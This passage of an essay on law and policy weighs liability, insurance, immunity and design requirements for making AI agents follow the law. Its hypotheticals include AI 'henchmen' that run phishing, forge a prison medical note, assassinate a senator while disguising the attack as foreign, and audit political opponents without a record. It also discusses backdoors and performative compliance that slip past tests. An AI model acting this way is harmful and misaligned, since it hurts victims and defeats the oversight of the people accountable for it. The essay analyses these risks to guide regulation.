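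AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. METR acknowledged that its report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An insurer could demand access as a condition of cover, but insurers competing for customers may not insist on it.

Lior's *Insuring AI* (2022) is more hopeful. It presents insurance as a way to regulate AI, since insurers can charge riskier companies more and refuse to cover the worst risks. Insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, but it is too early to know whether these will give them the data to reward safer designs. At the 2025 workshop on law-following AI, some participants also expected that liability modeled on respondeat superior or corporate law could give private companies adequate incentives,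 and noted that markets already constrain them. Lior's hope seems most reasonable for frequent, moderate losses such as billing fraud, because insurers would soon have many claims to learn from, whereas they would have very few for rare disasters.

### An innocent command carried out by criminal means

Even a solvent, insured and identified principal may not deserve to pay. Weil's user asked for a profitable internet business and got a phishing operation. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called such problems a "responsibility gap", arguing that the makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to predict its behavior and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Lawfare considers full responsibility unjust in such cases, probably because people ordinarily deserve punishment for what they chose to do, and Weil's user did not choose fraud.

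Defenders of strict liability can reply that making someone pay is different from blaming them. Either the victim or the principal must bear the loss, and the principal chose to use the agent and hoped to profit from it. This is a good argument for compensation. The user should probably have to return the stolen money, and a developer that profits from selling agents can reasonably cover much of the rest. But the argument doesn't justify prison or punitive damages, because those do express blame.

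Compensation alone deters too little when p is low. If victims lose $5 million and p is 5%, the textbook formula gives damages of $100 million, of which $95 million makes up for the violations that nobody caught. Charging that extra amount may be fair to a principal who planned the fraud, but it is much less fair to one who knew nothing about it. So the better agents are at hiding their violations, the more a system that relies on damages has to overcharge the innocent principals whose agents are caught.

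O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ways to tie liability to the principal's own wrongdoing. Courts could treat developing, possessing, deploying or using an AI henchman as careless in itself, much as an employer may be liable for hiring someone known to be dangerous. A developer that recklessly failed to make its agents law-following could owe punitive damages, and legislatures could add civil penalties for an agent's violation even when it harmed nobody. They also consider extending negligence to purely financial losses when an agent acts criminally, which would help Weil's phishing victims. These rules would give developers a reason to build law-following agents while keeping liability in place. They are fairest when applied to developers, who can test what they have built. An ordinary user can't tell a henchman from a law-following agent without a reliable label, and somebody would have to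 run the tests that support the label.

### Policing many agents

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law-following agents would need less policing. If the state can't trust AI agents to obey the law, it may have to spend more on enforcement as their number grows. With law-following agents, it could spend that money elsewhere or return it to taxpayers. It would also have less reason to monitor private agents, which would protect their principals' privacy and give officials fewer chances to misuse what they find. The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the burden of policing, because the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and even experienced investigators with the company's cooperation could not read everything.

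The saving depends on the agents actually following the law, which nobody can yet guarantee. The state would also have to check how agents are designed and stop people from replacing law-following agents with henchmen. This might still cost less than investigating each violation, because a few developers train most of the leading models and many more people use them. The saving would be smaller for models that anyone can download and modify.

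Some participants at the 2025 workshop worried instead that law-following agents might enforce the law too well. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. Lawfare gives the example of traffic cameras. Zurich scrapped a speed camera that had brought in millions in fines. Many rules are tolerable partly because officials enforce them selectively, and legislators may never have meant them to apply to every small breach. If every agent refused to take part in any technical violation, such rules would suddenly become much stricter.

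Designers would also have to decide questions that courts now decide case by case. A developer would choose whether its agent follows the literal text of a law or its purpose, and that choice would apply across millions of transactions. An agent that had learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman, which could itself be unlawful discrimination. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the related problem that a single trial judge might be able to change how every law-following agent in the country interprets a statute.

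These are serious problems, but liability shares some of them. Lawsuits also become rigid when violations are easy to detect. In 2022, a Munich court awarded €100 to a website visitor because the site had loaded fonts from Google's servers and so disclosed the visitor's IP address. People then used software to find other such sites and sent their owners demands for money. If AI agents become good at finding violations and filing claims, a system that relies on liability could also end up enforcing every minor rule. And O'Keefe and colleagues don't want perfect obedience, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

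It is harder to decide how far governments should require privately held agents to follow the law. Under the strictest option, developers would have to prove to a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that an agent was safe before releasing it. O'Keefe and colleagues think the basic case for testing private agents against some core set of laws is clear, since the state has an interest in having its most fundamental laws obeyed. But they warn that badly designed approval rules could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty, and that strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could create new dangers. Lawfare adds that such rules tend to favor established firms and could concentrate power in them.

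Milder rules could require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them, or to explain how they manage the risk of lawbreaking. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can bear the cost of such rules more easily than ordinary users can, because developers are fewer and have more money. But they are unsure which ex ante requirements are justified for private actors, and they doubt the question can be settled without more specific proposals.

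## Government principals: immunity and control over enforcement

O'Keefe and colleagues are much more confident about what to require of governments than of private principals. They would require proof that an AI agent follows the law before a government uses it in any role where breaking the law could seriously threaten life or liberty. Such an agent might apply for warrants, read tax records, decide who gets benefits, fly a drone or give orders to soldiers. It could do more harm than most private agents, and its victims would usually have a harder time suing.

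### Who pays when an official breaks the law

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The US federal government has consented to some tort suits, and the states vary in how much they allow. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. When federal employees commit ordinary torts on the job, a 1988 law makes the United States the defendant instead of the employee. 42 U.S.C. § 1983 still lets people sue state officials for violating the Constitution. The equivalent suit against federal officials comes from *Bivens*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that the Court has since cut back drastically.

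Even when a plaintiff wins, the official seldom pays. Governments nearly always indemnify police officers, paying the damages for them. In the earlier formula, a principal weighed the gain G against p × D, but an official weighs G against p times their own share of D, which may be close to zero. Raising the damages, the usual remedy for a low p, then mostly costs taxpayers more. A large enough bill may still lead a city to retrain its police, but Lawfare points out that top officials have a weaker reason to prevent torts when the public pays for them. An official may also value what they gain by breaking the law, such as winning an election, more than any sum of public money.

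Criminal law is a stronger deterrent. Federal statutes make it a crime for officials to willfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, and the most serious violations carry the death penalty. The president can pardon federal crimes, but a subordinate can't count on a pardon, and a later administration may prosecute. The law professor Jack Goldsmith calls this threat "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". Human officials may also refuse because of their reputations, the prospect of a congressional hearing or their conscience. An AI henchman has none of these reasons to refuse. It considers only the consequences for its principal, which immunity and indemnification already reduce.

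### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with the case of a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner is disrespectful to a guard. To make an example of the prisoner, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner tries to get an emergency court order, but their lawyer can't call back until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged.

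If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue under section 1983, which applies to any "person" who violates someone's constitutional rights while acting under state authority. The Supreme Court held in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs, including interference with prescribed treatment, violates the Eighth Amendment, so qualified immunity probably wouldn't protect the warden. The prisoner can't sue the state, which O'Keefe and colleagues assume has immunity as strong as Alabama's. But the state will probably indemnify the warden by paying the prisoner's damages.

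Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note. It isn't a "person" under section 1983, so the prisoner can't sue it. Since the agent owes no damages, the state has nothing to indemnify. The medical staff believed the note, and an honest mistake doesn't ordinarily violate the Eighth Amendment. The state itself is still immune. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner has no remedy, and that this is only because an AI agent replaced the human warden.

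That conclusion is a little too strong, because the prisoner could try to sue the officials who installed or supervised the AI warden. Section 1983 doesn't make supervisors vicariously liable, so under *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) the prisoner would have to prove that the officials themselves knew of a substantial risk to prisoners and disregarded it. An official who knew that the system had forged notes before might well lose. An official who bought a system with a clean record would probably win, and could also claim qualified immunity, because no court has clearly established when using an AI warden is unconstitutional.

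The developer may be a better defendant. A private company doesn't ordinarily share the state's immunity, and product liability is better suited to physical injuries like the prisoner's damaged eyesight than to financial losses like those of Weil's phishing victims. The prisoner would still have to prove a defect, and would have no private developer to sue if the state built the system itself. A county jail would also be easier to sue than a state prison, because local governments count as "persons" under section 1983 and can be liable for their official policies. So the prisoner may have some remedy, but a much less certain one than a suit against a human warden.

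An injunction would avoid the state's immunity, since federal courts can order state officials to stop violating the Constitution even when they can't make the state pay. But in the example, an injunction would come too late. O'Keefe and colleagues add in a footnote that a henchman might also work around an injunction against its principal. This worry seems weaker in a prison, where a judge can order the human staff to hand over the medicine.

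It is stronger when an agent acts alone or very fast. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, warn that AI systems may act before a court can intervene, so victims could only sue afterward. They also expect victims to have trouble finding out that the government was responsible, since an agent that hacks a rival politician need not reveal whom it works for. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, give the example of agents at the tax agency that pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of that decision. In such cases p, as defined earlier, would be low even if Congress abolished every immunity.

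### A principal who may escape prosecution

In another example from O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens but polls much better against Stephens's running mate. Palmer uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to kill Stephens. The agents learn that the senator will cross Michigan's Mackinac Bridge in a self-driving campaign bus. They hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

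The example is based on Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024). The majority held that a president is absolutely immune from prosecution for acts within the president's exclusive constitutional authority. Sotomayor argued that this would protect a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival, since the president commands the armed forces. Other lawyers, including Ned Foley, think she reads too much into the majority opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues don't need to settle the dispute, because a president who found Sotomayor's reading plausible might be confident enough to give the order, and a court could reject the claim of immunity only after the rival was dead.

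The order is unlawful on either reading, and human soldiers would have a duty to disobey it. Any who obeyed could be guilty of murder under military law. The president could pardon them for that, but not for murder under Michigan law. If AI agents carry out the order, there may be no soldier who could refuse it or be prosecuted for obeying. Prosecutors could still charge any human who knowingly helped, but Palmer's AI adviser can pass orders down the chain of command by itself.

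### Officials who can refuse

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny, which loyal AI agents would weaken. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter note that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because people inside the government spoke up, whereas the government will design its AI systems to keep secrets.

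Human officials often don't refuse illegal orders. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and Sean O'Keefe, 2026) describes the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which forbids punishing federal employees who refuse such orders. Most employees have never heard of it. In 2025, a court barred the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, from Social Security records. Many employees kept giving the team access for fear of losing their jobs. In January 2026, Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor, quit after being ordered to stop investigating an immigration agent who had killed a woman in Minneapolis. Quitting is a weaker check than refusing, but it can alert the public, which a henchman's obedience would not.

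A law-following agent might be better than many humans at refusing illegal orders, since it wouldn't fear losing its job. But it would restore only part of the check that human officials provide. Officials sometimes also resist orders that are lawful but cruel, and an agent that refuses only illegal orders would carry those out. Some people would welcome this, because voters elect a president to carry out policies that civil servants may dislike. Anyone who values officials' resistance for its own sake would have to keep humans in some of these jobs, even if the agents always followed the law.

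### Suing, banning or testing

The two sides largely agree about governments. Even Weil calls liability "a weak tool for influencing the behavior of national governments". Lawfare reports that few participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI contested the premise that liability would deter governmental AI agents less than human officials. The workshop probably attracted people sympathetic to law-following AI, so Weil's agreement is better evidence.

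One response is to make governments easier to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could create a right to sue the federal government for harm done by AI henchmen under its control, and remove the immunities that would otherwise block such suits. The prisoner in a state prison would need a different reform, such as amending section 1983 to cover AI agents and make the state pay for what they do. Either change would compensate victims but would do less to deter officials, because the money would still come from the public.

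Another option is to "just say no" and keep AI agents out of government, or at least out of its most dangerous jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues are skeptical of this but don't rule it out. Citizens would lose the benefits of faster and better public services. The government may also need trusted AI systems to oversee private ones that humans can't evaluate unaided, and foreign rivals may adopt agents anyway. These arguments are stronger against a general ban than a narrow one, since a country could use AI agents to process tax returns and still require a human to run each prison.

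O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan favor requiring an AI agent to reach a minimum score on an evaluation of how well it follows the law before it can take a sensitive government job. They would have Congress make this a condition of the money that agencies need to buy and run AI agents. The condition would cover the most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration, but could leave out harmless work like designing leaflets for national parks.

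Testing also has drawbacks. O'Keefe and colleagues think perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that it could slow the government's adoption of AI and so make the state less capable. They are optimistic that careful design can avoid this, but admit that nobody has done that design work yet. A test can also miss both performative compliance and backdoors, such as a secret phrase that switches off an agent's legal constraints. Backdoors seem especially worrying in government because the principal who wants one may also control the test.

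### Who would enforce the requirement?

A government that can block lawsuits may also be able to waive, rewrite or ignore a rule about how its AI agents must be designed. Congress could drop the funding condition when the president's party holds a majority, or exempt the armed forces in an emergency. An administration could also retrain an agent after it passed the test.

The president could also change what counts as legal. The president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates this to Justice Department lawyers. If government agents had to accept those interpretations, a legal memo might be enough to make them treat Palmer's order as lawful. If they could reject the interpretations, requiring them to follow the law might intrude on the president's constitutional powers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not,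 but they want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power. Telling agents to predict what a court would decide doesn't fully solve the problem, since many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to reach a court.

An independent agency could run the tests, but it might not stay independent. According to Gotbaum and O'Keefe, the Supreme Court recently held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that, with few exceptions, the president may fire the heads of independent agencies at will. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) leave open whether oversight bodies can see enough of what the executive branch does and still be independent of the president. They also ask how anyone could be confident that an AI system the government has bought meets the legal requirements and has no backdoor.

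The best reply to this objection starts from an analogy that O'Keefe and colleagues draw with corporations and governments. The law constrains corporations in advance, rather than only fining them after they do harm. It grants charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make a corporation break the law violate their duty to it. Courts can bar some offenders from running companies and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Constitutions rely even more on designing institutions to prevent lawbreaking. The US Constitution divides power so that imprisoning someone usually requires several institutions to cooperate, and Congress can remove lawbreaking officials and disqualify them from office. Convicted felons generally can't join the FBI or the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if society doesn't trust lawbreakers with such power,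 it shouldn't trust AI henchmen with it either.

The analogy is a good reason to want law-following agents in government, but it doesn't show that anyone could make a determined president use them. Constitutional safeguards also fail when the people who operate them stop cooperating. Still, a design requirement has an advantage over liability because it takes more work to evade. An official with immunity can simply wait for a court to dismiss the case, but someone evading a design requirement has to act beforehand, by faking a test, retraining an agent or buying a different one. That takes time and probably involves engineers and officials who could refuse or tell a journalist. This advantage will shrink if AI agents take over the engineering as well.

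O'Keefe and colleagues also propose ways to enforce the requirement without punishing anyone. Courts already set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies, and they could treat any regulatory directive from an AI henchman as void. This avoids much of the immunity problem, because the federal government has already consented to many suits that ask for something other than money. It would work well for a regulation or a permit denial, which has no effect once a court cancels it, but it would not help the passengers on the senator's bus.

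The technical proposals would act earlier. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a law-following ID. Congress could also require the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified ones, much as Apple controls which apps people can install on an iPhone. An official who wanted a henchman would then have to get around the hardware as well as the test. But a president who controlled the certifier could have a henchman approved. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for a private certifier, which would be further from the president's control but might depend on the government for business. Congress could not simply keep the job for itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.
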